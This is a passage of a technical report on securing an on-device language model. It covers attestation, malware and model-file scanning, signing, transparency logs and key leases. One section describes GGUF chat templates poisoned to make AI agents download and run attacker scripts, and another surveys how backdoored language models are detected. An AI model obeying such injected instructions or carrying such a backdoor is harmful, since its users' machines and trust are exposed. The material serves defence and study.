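| POSSIBLE_RISK | Play Protect is off | Ask the user to turn it on |
| MEDIUM_RISK | It found potentially harmful apps | Ask the user to act on the warnings, and possibly block the phone if they can't |
| HIGH_RISK | It found dangerous apps | As for MEDIUM_RISK |
| UNEVALUATED | No result, for example because the device is not trustworthy enough | None given |

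Another signal, app access risk, shows whether other running apps have permissions that would let them view the screen, draw over the provider's app or control the phone. It distinguishes apps from Google Play or the phone's maker from apps installed elsewhere, and it excludes accessibility tools that have passed a Google review. An app that can capture the screen can read a user's conversation with a private assistant without accessing the model. The malware in the January campaign asked for accessibility permissions for this kind of spying. But the signal is based on what an app could do, so a harmless screen-sharing app may also trigger it.

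On Android 13 and later, both signals require the user to have installed or updated the provider's app through Google Play, so a missing signal is weak evidence of infection. Android Developers estimated that this rule would remove optional signals from about 7% of responses, which would be 70,000 of the provider's million phones if they matched the average.

Companies that manage their employees' PCs can collect similar information, including whether the antivirus program is on, whether its signatures are current and what it last found. A provider that ships a model to the public usually has no access to this information, but a company that installs the model on its own PCs does.

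### Who vouches for the report

An infected device can report that it is healthy. In May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI model on Hugging Face installed malware that steals passwords and other data from Windows PCs. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes how the malware gained administrator rights, added exclusions to Microsoft Defender, and tried to disable two Windows features that help security software observe running programs. Because Defender skips whatever is on its exclusion list, a management system could have received an accurate report that Defender was on and up to date and had found nothing.

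A health report is more trustworthy if a chain of checks connects it to a root of trust. On a recent Android phone, the secure hardware attests to the boot state, and verified boot checks the system that runs Play Protect. But the hardware does not sign the result of the malware scan, so malware that takes over Android after startup could falsify that result while leaving the boot evidence unchanged. The Play Protect signal is therefore useful for finding malicious apps but is weak evidence that no malware controls the operating system.

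PCs have the same limitation. Measured boot can show that the right antivirus driver loaded, but not whether someone has since disabled it or added an exclusion. A small attested program beneath the operating system could check the scanner, but it could read only raw memory and would have to determine which parts belonged to which program.

Even an accurate report that a phone has no malware does little to rule out theft of the model, because the phone's owner does not need malware to copy the weights.

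### False alarms among a million phones

Suppose 1% of the million phones are infected, and a malware check flags 95% of infected phones and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

| | Infected | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 9,900 | 19,400 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 980,100 | 980,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

More than half of the alerts are false. If *p* is the share of phones infected, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged phone is really infected is

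*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)) = 9,500 / 19,400 ≈ 49%.

A much smaller share of alerts is correct when infections are rare. If one phone in 1,000 is infected, the same check produces 950 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only 8.7% of alerts are correct. If one phone in 100,000 is infected, it produces about 10,000 false alerts and fewer than ten true ones.

Catching every infected phone would only raise the share of correct alerts from 49% to 50%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 91%. If a second check on the flagged phones had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, it would leave 9,025 true alerts and 99 false ones. But two scanners that use the same signatures or heuristics will often make the same mistakes.

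The provider should therefore not block phones automatically on a single malware alert. In this example, blocking would lock out 9,900 users with clean phones and 9,500 with infected phones, most of whom are victims themselves. Asking flagged users to run a scan would do much less harm. Google advises developers to collect verdicts for a while before enforcing anything. The provider would then learn that 1.94% of phones trigger an alert, but it would still have to investigate a sample to find out how many alerts were correct.

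### Code inside model files

A downloaded model file can itself carry malware, and the risk depends on the file format. Many PyTorch models use pickle, Python's format for storing objects, and loading a pickle file can run any code its author put there. Formats such as SafeTensors and GGUF are not meant to run code, but flaws in the software that reads them, like those in llama.cpp, can still let an attacker compromise the device.

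A safer format does not guarantee that a model file is safe to load. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in loading methods that restore a complete model and that their developers advertise as secure. Each flaw let a model file run arbitrary code, and some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular machine-learning library.

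Most model scanners are static, which means they read the file without running it and look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. An attacker can evade them by using a function that is not on the list, and they sometimes flag harmless models that use listed functions. Static scanning can produce many alerts. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models.

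Static scanners flag far more models than are malicious. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran several scanners on 10,000 models from public repositories. The scanners flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed that eight were malicious. The other 98.6% of the alerts were false, for the same reason as in the phone example.

#### Running the model to see what it does

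Ali and Case built a behavioural scanner, ModelShield, which loads and runs each model in an isolated process. It records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. Machine-learning software makes thousands of these calls in normal operation, so ModelShield marks when the model is loading or computing and traces the calls that result, including those from any processes the model starts. It then compares the calls with 195 attack patterns. One pattern matches a process that reads a private login key, connects to an outside server and sends data there.

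The table compares ModelShield with four static scanners, including PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses. The first two result columns come from an existing test set. The last column covers malicious models that ModelShield found on Hugging Face between March and May 2026.

| Scanner | Malicious test files caught (of 84) | Harmless test files flagged (of 252) | Malicious Hugging Face models caught (of 41) |
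|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

ModelShield's 37 misses make it look less effective than it is. In 23 cases the planted code ran but did nothing harmful, such as printing a message. Five files needed software that was not installed, and ModelShield caught them once it was. Its perfect score in the last column is also misleading, because the 41 models were selected using ModelShield itself. It caught five of the eight confirmed malicious models in the 10,000-model sample. Of the other three, two crashed before their code ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

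The 41 models came from a scan of 105,000 on Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600. Ali and Case found none among 40,000 models on two other sites. One of the 41 gave the attacker remote control of the computer, and users downloaded it 108 times in three days before ModelShield flagged it. Its page described a model with about 300 MB of weights, but the file was 10.2 KB, so a user who checked the size would have had good reason to be suspicious.

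ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.5 seconds or less for the static scanners. That is practical for a repository, which can scan each model once for all its users. It is less practical on a phone, and ModelShield's 5 GB limit per file would exclude the provider's model. A repository should use ModelShield together with a static scanner, which can find code that never runs during ModelShield's test. The repository should also treat an unfinished scan as a failure, because ModelAudit hung on three of the 41 malicious models.

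### Instructions hidden beside the weights

A model file can be dangerous even if loading it runs no code. GGUF files usually contain a chat template, text that controls how the inference program formats a conversation for the model. Pillar Security (2025) warned that an attacker could hide instructions in the template, which the model would receive along with the user's messages. Hugging Face and LM Studio responded that vetting models was up to users.

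At first, nobody seemed to be distributing malicious templates. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson examined the templates of about 157,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026, downloading only the first 20 MB or so of each file. He found about 50 distinct templates, none of them malicious. Some differed from the template on the model's web page, but generally for innocent reasons, such as support for different software.

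By late November, a researcher who searched 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories had found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). Two of them had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that inference programs ignore. An altered template made the model start each answer with a command that would launch the program. The model otherwise chatted normally, and the computer became infected only if the user ran the command.

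The other three repositories tried to use the victim's language model to install malware. Their templates targeted AI agents, which can run commands on the user's computer. When a conversation contained certain words, the template gave the model a false system instruction to download and run the attackers' script. The researcher could not determine what the script did.

This kind of attack is hard for ordinary antivirus software to recognise because the model file contains no malicious program and the command comes from an agent that the user installed to run commands. However, the researcher released a tool that scans the template for suspicious instructions without running the model. The Hong Kong journalist 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, also advises users not to let agents run commands without confirmation.

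According to 黃, the attackers first published clean models and added the malicious templates in an update on 26 November, so a user would have had to scan more than once.

### Backdoors in the weights

A model has a backdoor if its weights have been poisoned to make it respond to a trigger. Backdoors are harder to find than malicious code or text because they are stored in billions of numbers. Researchers look for them by testing the model's outputs or comparing its weights with those of clean models.

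Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that looks for signs of backdoor triggers in models with public weights. It lets the model generate text without a prompt, because a model may memorise the trigger during training and reproduce it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, a range that includes the provider's model, which has 8 billion.

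Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. The method may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method's basic assumption on a backdoor that responds to users who express an obsession with a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

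Another method feeds a model's output back to it as the next input and watches for the hidden behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports 23 triggers in 1,067 rounds on backdoored models, and two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean ones. The method did worse on Llama 3.2. The backdoored version revealed its trigger once in 190 rounds, while the clean version produced both false alarms in 193 rounds.

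If those rates held, a user would need about 570 rounds for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. Over those rounds, the backdoored model would produce about three alarms and the clean model about six. The rates are very uncertain because they come from only three events, but they don't help the user tell the two models apart.

Tests on the weights can also flag clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a model with how it changed clean models. The method caught every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models whose training had used different settings. Rescaling the changes to a typical size removed both false alarms. The user would also need clean models for comparison, which a provider that trains its own model is unlikely to publish.

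*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that caught all three backdoored models in a small test, including one with 8 billion weights. The scanner also rated all five clean models "suspicious", so a user who got that rating would not know whether to delete the model.

Whatever the method, the user has to test the compressed file, because compressing a model can activate hidden behaviour. *Mind the Gap* demonstrated this with three language models and nine of GGUF's smaller number formats.

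### What scanners cannot read

The protections that keep the provider's weights secret also prevent malware scanners from reading them. Until the phone has the key, the encrypted model file looks like 8 GB of random data, so malware signatures cannot match anything inside it. After decryption, the weights are in a TEE, a protected virtual machine or a realm, and an Android antivirus app cannot read that memory. Huang and colleagues sort the published defences for on-device models into obfuscation, authorisation, TEEs and watermarking, none of which involves scanning the model for the user.

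The provider can scan the file before encrypting it, but the user has to trust the provider's report of the result. A monitor on Android can still observe data crossing the virtual machine's boundary, such as network traffic. That might reveal an assistant that sends conversations to a server, but not one that gives subtly bad advice.

Scanners also add risk. An antivirus program needs broad access to files and running programs, and it has to read untrusted files, so a flaw in its file-reading code can give an attacker the same access. A faulty update can be just as damaging, as in July 2024, when an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

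Users may also grant that access to the wrong program. In the January 2026 Android campaign, malware reached phones through TrustBastion, which TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes as a fake antivirus app. The app told users their phones were infected, then asked them to install an update that contained the malware.

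## How the user can check the provider

Malware scanners cannot read weights that the provider has encrypted, so the user needs other evidence about the model. The user may want to know whether the model is the one the provider published, whether the runtime (the program that runs the model) does only what the provider says, whether prompts stay on the phone, and whether everyone receives the same updates. The last question matters because a provider under legal pressure, or a dishonest employee, could send an altered version to one user, and nobody else would see it.

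### Signed models

The easiest way for a user to check the provider is to verify the model's signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains tools for signing models of any format and size, and its specification covers the hashes of the files in a model's folder. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes similar work with Google's Kaggle, another site for sharing models. Checking signatures is less common than signing models. Even on servers that download models automatically, verification is a manual step, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026).

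Many of these signatures use Sigstore, a service that removes the need to guard a signing key for years. The publisher proves its identity through an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore stores the signature and certificate in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that if a rogue employee signs an altered model in the publisher's name, the publisher can find the signature in the log. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log does not show which website distributed the file.

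A provenance record also describes how the file was made. *Atlas* (2025) proposes such a record for a model's whole lifecycle. Each organisation that processes the data or the model signs a statement about what it did, and a public log links these statements into a chain. A user would normally leave the checking to a verification service. Atlas also lets producers encrypt a model before signing it, so a provider that keeps its weights secret could take part.

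The signature has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs the weights but not the templates and configuration files. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on open model sites rarely do this.

### Public logs of released software

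A provider can validly sign two versions of an app and send one of them to a single user. A public log makes this harder to hide. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* announced that every production Google app for Android released after 1 May 2026 would have an entry in an append-only log that anyone can read. The log also covers the parts of Android that Google updates separately from the rest of the system. Google calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent", because a thief with a stolen key can validly sign an app that Google never meant to release.

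Each entry contains the hash of an app file, the type of hash, the app's package name and its version number, according to Google. The log arranges the entries in a hash tree, like the one a phone can use to check blocks of the model. With four entries whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄, the root is

*R* = H(H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)).

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₄ and H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), and the user recalculates *R*. An inclusion proof like this takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, in a log with a million entries. A consistency proof shows that a newer tree extends the old one without changing or deleting any entries.

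A dishonest operator could still show one user a separate tree that contains an extra entry. Both trees would pass every check, so somebody has to compare the roots that different people see. Independent organisations called witnesses can do this by checking that each root extends the previous one and then signing it. Google plans to connect its log to a public network of witnesses and encourages outsiders to monitor the log in the meantime.

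A public entry may also go unnoticed. In an example from Google, one version of Google Play Services consists of 11 files on a single phone, all with the same package name and version number. Phones with other languages or screens need different files. An extra entry for a version built to spy on one person might therefore look ordinary.

Google's description of the log mentions apps and system modules but not model weights. Other companies cannot yet use the log, though Google engineer Billy Lau says in Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* (2026) that Google is working on giving them access.

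The provider with a million phones could run its own log without revealing its model. Every phone receives the same encrypted file *C*, so the provider can publish H(*C*), and any user can hash the 8 GB file and compare. The protected environment should also hash the decrypted weights *W* and compare the result with a published H(*W*), because the weights a phone gets from *C* depend on the key the server sends.

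### Reproducible builds

If the provider publishes the runtime's source code, users also need to know that the program on their phones came from it. They can check this if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same bytes. Developers make builds reproducible by removing details such as timestamps and folder names and by recording the rest of the build environment. Liu and Tsai report in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) that more than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a widely used Linux system, pass continuous reproducibility tests.

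Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on running models in protected environments, explains that source code alone is not enough because a model owner who controls the build could add a function that reveals users' data and leave it out of the published source. If the build is reproducible, one party can publish the program, and others can build it from the source themselves and check that the results match. Every step has to be reproducible, including packaging the program into the image that the hardware measures. If any step is not, experts can use analysis tools to compare the program with its source, but this takes more skill and gives a less certain answer.

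#### Rebuilding a compressed model

The same idea applies to model files. Publishers usually sign the full-precision weights, but people who run models at home mostly use compressed copies, often made by someone else. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded collections of GGUF models on Hugging Face to see whether an outsider could repeat the compression and get the same file. None recorded enough information, because none fully described the software environment that produced the compressed file. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the collections.

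The environment matters because a processor can calculate *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding or two. Suppose a computer keeps only two digits. If it rounds once at the end, 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.02 = 1.46 becomes 1.5. If it first rounds the product, 1.44, to 1.4 and then adds 0.02, the result is 1.42, which becomes 1.4. Small differences like this can make the compression program choose a different scale for a block of weights, which changes the stored bytes.

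Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from one publisher, but the published descriptions were enough for only one. After they added the number format of each part of the model and turned off the combined rounding, seven matched exactly on an ordinary PC processor. Turning it off did not measurably reduce quality in the one model they tested. They could not recreate the publisher's calibration data. Their version differed by only about 0.005% at the median but changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of data, so publishers need to release the calibration file itself.

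An approximate match is not enough. In Liu and Tsai's tests, an attacker could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights at random, or 16 million weights in a model with 8 billion, and hide the changes among the differences that normally occur between builds. Even an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the model during compression, because an original that already contains a backdoor will also produce an exact match.

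### Keeping the model off the network

Blocking a model's network access protects prompts even if nobody understands the weights. On Android, AICore runs Gemini Nano without direct internet access and follows a set of privacy rules called Private Compute Core, which Google (2024) says it introduced in 2021. According to Google, only a full Android system update can change the short list of system packages that can connect to AICore, so an ordinary app update cannot add to the list. Google also says that AICore keeps each request separate and stores no record of the prompt or the answer.

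These rules do not cover the app that uses the model. The app sees the prompt first and may have its own internet access. Google also offers developers a tool that automatically sends requests to a larger model in the cloud when Gemini Nano is unavailable. So even on a phone with AICore, a user cannot assume that a prompt stayed on the phone.

A user can switch off the phone's network connections and see whether the assistant still works. If it does, the model runs locally, but the app could still save the conversation and send it later. Watching the phone's traffic would not rule this out, since a day's prompts may take up only a few kilobytes and could pass for an encrypted update check.

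The provider could copy AICore's design by giving its protected virtual machine no direct network access. A small open-source app would download the encrypted model and carry the attestation messages. Those messages are only a few kilobytes long, and the phone can send them before the user types anything.

### Checking the phone from a second device

A compromised phone can report that it is healthy, so a careful user needs a second device to check it. According to Google, the user can check an app against Google's log by connecting the phone to a computer, copying the installed files, hashing them and requesting inclusion proofs. A free tool called Uraniborg repeats this for every installed package and marks each one true or false. However, Android still supplies the files, so an attacker who controls it could supply clean copies.

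Hardware attestation avoids that problem for the operating system. GrapheneOS publishes Auditor, an open-source app that lets one phone verify another's hardware-signed evidence. At the first check, the verifying phone pins the other phone's key. Later checks confirm that the hardware is the same and report its boot state and patch level. The first check is especially useful for someone who bought the phone from a reseller. That check depends on Google's root key and a list of approved boot keys. GrapheneOS signs and dates its own list so an attacker cannot substitute an old one.

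The provider could also let the user's second phone send challenges to the protected virtual machine. The hardware would sign the same evidence that it signs for the provider's server, but the user would verify it.

### From a measurement to audited source

Suppose the virtual machine answers with a measurement *m*. This proves that the phone loaded an image whose hash is *m*, but an image that copies every prompt to a stranger also has a valid measurement. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe attestation as proof of a program's identity, which does not mean the program is harmless. They built AEGIS, a protected version of the servers that pass requests between users and AI companies, and designed four steps that link a measurement to source code:

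1. **Audit.** The user, or someone acting for the user, reads the source code *s*.
2. **Reproduce.** They build it with the published recipe *R* and confirm that the result has the measurement *m*.
3. **Pin.** They check the operator's signature on *s*, *R* and *m*, confirm that a public log contains the same record, and store *m*.
4. **Attest.** At each session, the user's software sends a nonce. It releases the prompt only if the evidence contains *m*, the nonce and a hash of the session's certificate.

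Without step 2, the operator could publish harmless source code and run something else. Without the public log, it could also give one user a release that no other auditor sees. Step 4 has to come before the user sends anything, because a user who sees the evidence afterwards cannot take back the prompt.

The audit is the weakest step, because a reviewer can overlook a flaw. Xie and colleagues kept the part of AEGIS that handles prompts to 851 lines. They also planted ten violations in the code and asked two AI coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten. These results are encouraging, but the pilot was small, and a dishonest operator would hide flaws more carefully.

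An inference runtime is much harder to audit than a program that only relays messages. Even the software for VECODI's tiny image classifier has almost 35,000 lines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a general-purpose program that contains no secrets and loads any model as data. Such a program might rarely need to change, so one careful audit could remain valid for many model versions.

### Both sides prove themselves

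Suppose the provider's assistant answers most questions on the phone but sends difficult ones to a larger model on the provider's server. In mutual attestation, the server checks evidence about the phone before releasing the model key *K*, and the user's phone checks evidence about the server before sending it a prompt.

Shepherd, Markantonakis and Jaloyan (2021), in *LIRA-V*, designed a three-message protocol for pairs of small chips. Applied to the phone and the server, it works like this, with *g* a public number as in the earlier example of a zero-knowledge proof:

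1. The phone picks a nonce *n*ₚ and a secret number *a*. It sends *n*ₚ and *g*ᵃ, and asks the server for evidence.
2. The server picks its own nonce *n*ₛ and secret number *b*, and calculates a session key *k* = KDF((*g*ᵃ)ᵇ). It measures its software to produce evidence *E*ₛ and signs H(*E*ₛ ‖ *n*ₚ ‖ *n*ₛ ‖ *g*ᵇ ‖ *g*ᵃ). It sends *n*ₛ and *g*ᵇ openly, and encrypts the evidence and signature with *k*.
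3. The phone calculates the same key as KDF((*g*ᵇ)ᵃ), decrypts the evidence and checks the signature and the measurement. If anything is wrong, it stops. Otherwise, it produces its own evidence *E*ₚ, signs H(*E*ₚ ‖ *n*ₚ ‖ *n*ₛ ‖ *g*ᵃ ‖ *g*ᵇ), and sends both, encrypted with *k*. The server then checks the phone's evidence in the same way.

Only after these checks does the server send *K* and the phone send the prompt, both encrypted with *k*.

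A small example shows how both sides get the same key. Suppose *g* = 5 and both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. If *a* = 6 and *b* = 15, the phone sends 8 and the server sends 19. The phone calculates 19⁶ and the server calculates 8¹⁵, and both get 2. An eavesdropper sees 8 and 19 but not *a* or *b*. Anyone could work out the secret numbers when they are this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do so at the sizes real systems use. LIRA-V uses an elliptic-curve version of the same exchange.

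The signatures cover both public values to stop an attacker in the middle. If the attacker replaces *g*ᵃ with their own value, the server signs that value, and the phone rejects the signature because it does not cover *g*ᵃ. The nonces again prevent replays.

The order also matters for privacy, because the side that starts the exchange sees the other's evidence before revealing its own. The provider should let the phone start, since the phone's evidence describes a private person's device and may show which security patches are missing.

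Shepherd and colleagues checked the protocol with Scyther, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, and found none. The check assumes that the underlying cryptography is perfect. On two small boards, the exchange took 11 seconds when each board attested 64 KB of memory and 31 seconds when each attested 256 KB, mostly because the chips hash slowly. A phone that recorded its measurements at startup would not have to repeat the hashing.

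Updates are a bigger obstacle. Each LIRA-V device stores the other's public key and expected measurement in read-only memory before deployment. That may suit two sensors in a factory, but the stored measurement of the provider's server would become out of date whenever the provider changed its software. The two programs also can't each contain the other's hash, because each hash would then depend on the other. Both sides could instead look up the expected measurements in a public log.

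Ménétrey and colleagues describe an earlier three-message protocol for TrustZone, in which a measuring program inside the TEE signs the evidence. They also mention MAGE, an extension of Intel's SGX that lets a group of protected programs verify one another without a trusted third party.

Mutual attestation helps the user only if the phone software that checks the server serves the user's interests. If the provider wrote the software at both ends, a successful exchange proves only that the provider's phone software accepted the provider's server. The code that checks the server should therefore be part of the operating system or an open-source app that independent experts have audited. AEGIS puts this check in a small program that runs on the user's own computer.

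### Agents, models and apps in separate realms

For AI agents that use other companies' apps, *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent, the model and the apps in separate realms on one device. Each realm starts from a public image, opens an encrypted connection to its owner and presents signed evidence. The owner then sends its secrets, such as the weights or the agent's code. The realms also verify one another before they exchange data through shared memory that Android cannot read. A travel app can therefore read the agent's request but not the rest of the conversation.

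The researchers tested AgenTEE on a small development board with a prototype version of realms. With a language model of about 1 billion weights, a typical chat answer took 290 seconds, compared with 278 seconds for ordinary programs on the same board. Across all their tests, AgenTEE added less than 5.15% to the total time. They expect answers to take much less time on phones.

AgenTEE mainly protects the companies. It assumes that users trust their own devices, while the companies trust neither the device's ordinary environment nor each other. Because the agent's code can arrive after the hardware has measured the realm, the measurement may cover only the public image. A user could verify that image and still not know what the agent does with a prompt. Including the agent's code in the public image would solve this, but the code's owner could no longer keep it secret.

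### Secret weights and inspection

The conflict between secrecy and inspection is sharpest for the weights:

1. The provider wants to hide the weights from the user, who can copy anything that a program under the user's control can read.
2. The phone must therefore hide the weights from every program the user controls.
3. A user who wants to search the weights for hidden behaviour has to run a program that reads them.
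4. The user therefore cannot search the weights.

Stronger hardware isolation blocks the user's inspection of the model as effectively as it blocks theft, so better hardware does not help the user check the provider. The user can still compare hashes, ask the model questions and monitor what data the phone sends. These checks would probably miss a backdoor that makes the model give one piece of bad advice in response to a rare phrase.

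#### Trusted auditors

An independent auditor could inspect the weights on the user's behalf under a confidentiality agreement and sign a statement about H(*W*), and the phone's evidence could show that the same weights are running. As some precedent, Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that a third party verified Amazon's restrictions on its staff's access to the computers behind its protected cloud environments. But showing that billions of weights contain no backdoor is much harder than reviewing access controls, and current scanners both miss backdoors and flag clean models. The auditor would also have to repeat the work for every update and might depend on the provider for payment.

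The provider could avoid showing the auditor its weights by running the auditor's tool in a protected environment that releases only a pass or a fail. Each verdict reveals at most one bit, and the weights take up 64 billion bits, so even a thousand tests would reveal almost nothing about them. The provider would need to confirm that the tool does not leak weights in other ways, and the user would need someone to confirm that it tests what the auditor says it tests.

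#### Publishing the runtime

A provider can also publish the runtime and keep only the weights secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish shared-source code, which the model's owner and the company running the computers can read, from open-source code, which anyone can read. Only open-source code lets users, or experts they choose, look for leaks.

Publishing the runtime lets users check much of what matters for privacy, because weights are data that determine what the model writes but cannot open a network connection. If the runtime has no way to send data out, prompts stay in the protected environment whatever the weights contain. This argument is weaker for agents. A model that can search the web or book a flight could put private text into a request, so the user also needs limits on what its tools may send. Publishing the code also lets attackers search it for memory errors, although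 they could study the compiled program anyway.

#### Open weights

A provider that publishes its weights no longer has to hide them from users or require evidence from phones before releasing them. Anyone can scan the model, or run it with software they trust on a computer without a network connection. If one expert finds a problem, everyone who has the same file benefits. But access to the weights is not enough on its own, as Liu and Tsai's result of zero out of 198 shows. Someone who downloads a compressed copy still relies on whoever compressed it.

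| What the user wants to know | Secret weights, closed runtime | Secret weights, open and reproducible runtime | Open weights and runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the published model? | Only if the user trusts the closed runtime to report its hash | Yes, if attestation covers the hash | Yes, by hashing the file |
| Does the runtime do only what the provider says? | Only if the user trusts the provider or an auditor | Yes, as far as audits can show | Yes, as far as audits can show |
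| Do prompts stay on the phone? | Only if the operating system blocks every route out | Yes, if neither the app nor the model's tools can send them | Yes, under the same conditions |
| Does everyone get the same update? | Yes, for files in a log with independent witnesses | Yes, for files in a log with independent witnesses | Yes, for files in a log with independent witnesses |
| Do the weights hide harmful behaviour? | Only an auditor can look | Only an auditor can look | Anyone can look, but may miss it |

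An open runtime with published hashes is the best compromise for a provider whose business depends on the 8 billion weights. It gives users evidence they can check on their first four questions without revealing the weights. A provider that earns its money from a larger model on its servers has less reason to hide the phone model and could publish its weights too.

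## Deciding whom to admit and what to do when a check fails

The simplest policy is for the provider to release the model only to phones that pass every check. This would turn away many honest users and treat a missing security patch the same as a forged certificate.

### An admission policy for the million phones

Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* recommends several levels of response. A server can allow a request, allow it with limits, ask the user to solve a CAPTCHA first, or deny it. Partial access is harder to offer when the server is releasing a model key, because a phone that has *K* can decrypt all 8 GB. For a middle level, the provider therefore has to offer a different product, such as a much smaller model whose theft it could tolerate, or an assistant that runs on its own server.

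The response to a failed check should depend on what the check protects. The boot state, the patch levels and the protected virtual machine's evidence indicate how well the weights are protected from theft, so a phone that fails any of these checks should not get the full model. Malware warnings mostly concern the user's own data and are often false, so a phone with a warning should lose some features instead.

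| Evidence | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain, nonce and session key | A mismatch or a revoked certificate | Retry, then offer only the server assistant |
| Protected virtual machine | Missing, unknown measurement, or debugging allowed | Smaller model |
| Boot state | Unlocked bootloader, or a boot key that is not on the provider's list | Smaller model |
| Patch levels | More than 12 months old | Smaller model until the user updates |
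| Number of recent attestations | Far above average | Hold the key until a person has reviewed the request |
| Play Protect and app access risk | A warning | Full model, but no access to email or files until the user responds |

Google is stricter with Gemini Nano, its own model for phones. Google's developer guide *GenAI Summarization API* states that the API does not support phones with unlocked bootloaders. Android Authority's *Google confirms* (2025) presumes that phone makers set such limits to hinder debugging and restrict what an attacker could learn.

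The server often cannot tell why a check failed. Apple explains in its guide to attestation for company-managed devices that a network fault, a compromised device and a counterfeit can all leave the server without an answer. Any information about the failure comes from the device itself and may be false. Apple suggests lowering a device's trust score when its attestation fails or is unexpectedly old. A lower score can lead to a manual investigation, a refusal of service or, on a company's own device, a remote wipe. A provider to the public can't wipe users' phones, but it can retry the check and then investigate.

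A device that reports attestation as "not supported" should not be exempt from the check, or attackers could avoid it by giving the same answer. Apple advises developers to treat this answer from App Attest as a possible sign of fraud, for instance if it suddenly becomes common on devices that should support the service.

### A seven-day key lease

A lease lets the model work offline for a while without giving the phone the key forever. For the million phones, it could work like this:

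1. The phone passes attestation, and the server sends *K* with a signed expiry date seven days ahead.
2. The protected virtual machine stores only the encrypted file *C* on disk. It decrypts the weights into protected memory when the user opens the assistant.
3. On each day that the phone is online, it sends new evidence, and the server extends the lease to seven days from then.
4. If the lease runs out, the virtual machine deletes *K* and clears the weights from memory. The encrypted file stays, so a later renewal only has to send the key.

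If the provider learns of a flaw in one phone model, it can stop renewing leases for that model. Every phone of that model whose protected software still works as designed then loses *K* within seven days, even if it stays offline. Online phones can lose it sooner, because the server can answer their next daily request with a signed instruction to delete the key.

Ending the lease does not remove a copy that somebody has already made. An attacker who can read the protected memory and write at 2 GB per second can copy the weights in four seconds, so even cutting the lease from seven days to one hour would leave 900 times as long as the attacker needs. The lease helps only with phones that nobody has broken into yet, and it keeps later versions of the model off phones that the provider no longer trusts.

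If the owner can tamper with every clock on the phone, the virtual machine can take the time from the server at each renewal and count from there, but it has to contact the server again after every restart.

Daily renewal makes the service more reliable. If phones renewed only on the last day of the lease, a one-day outage of the provider's server would cut off about a seventh of users, or 143,000 people. With daily renewal, a phone that was online the day before has at least six days left when the outage begins. The same margin would cover outages of Play Integrity, which Google tells developers to plan for.

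Under a seven-day lease, a user who spends ten days without a connection loses the assistant for the last three. A three-day grace period during which the model keeps running would make this a ten-day lease. The smaller model is a better fallback because it needs no lease.

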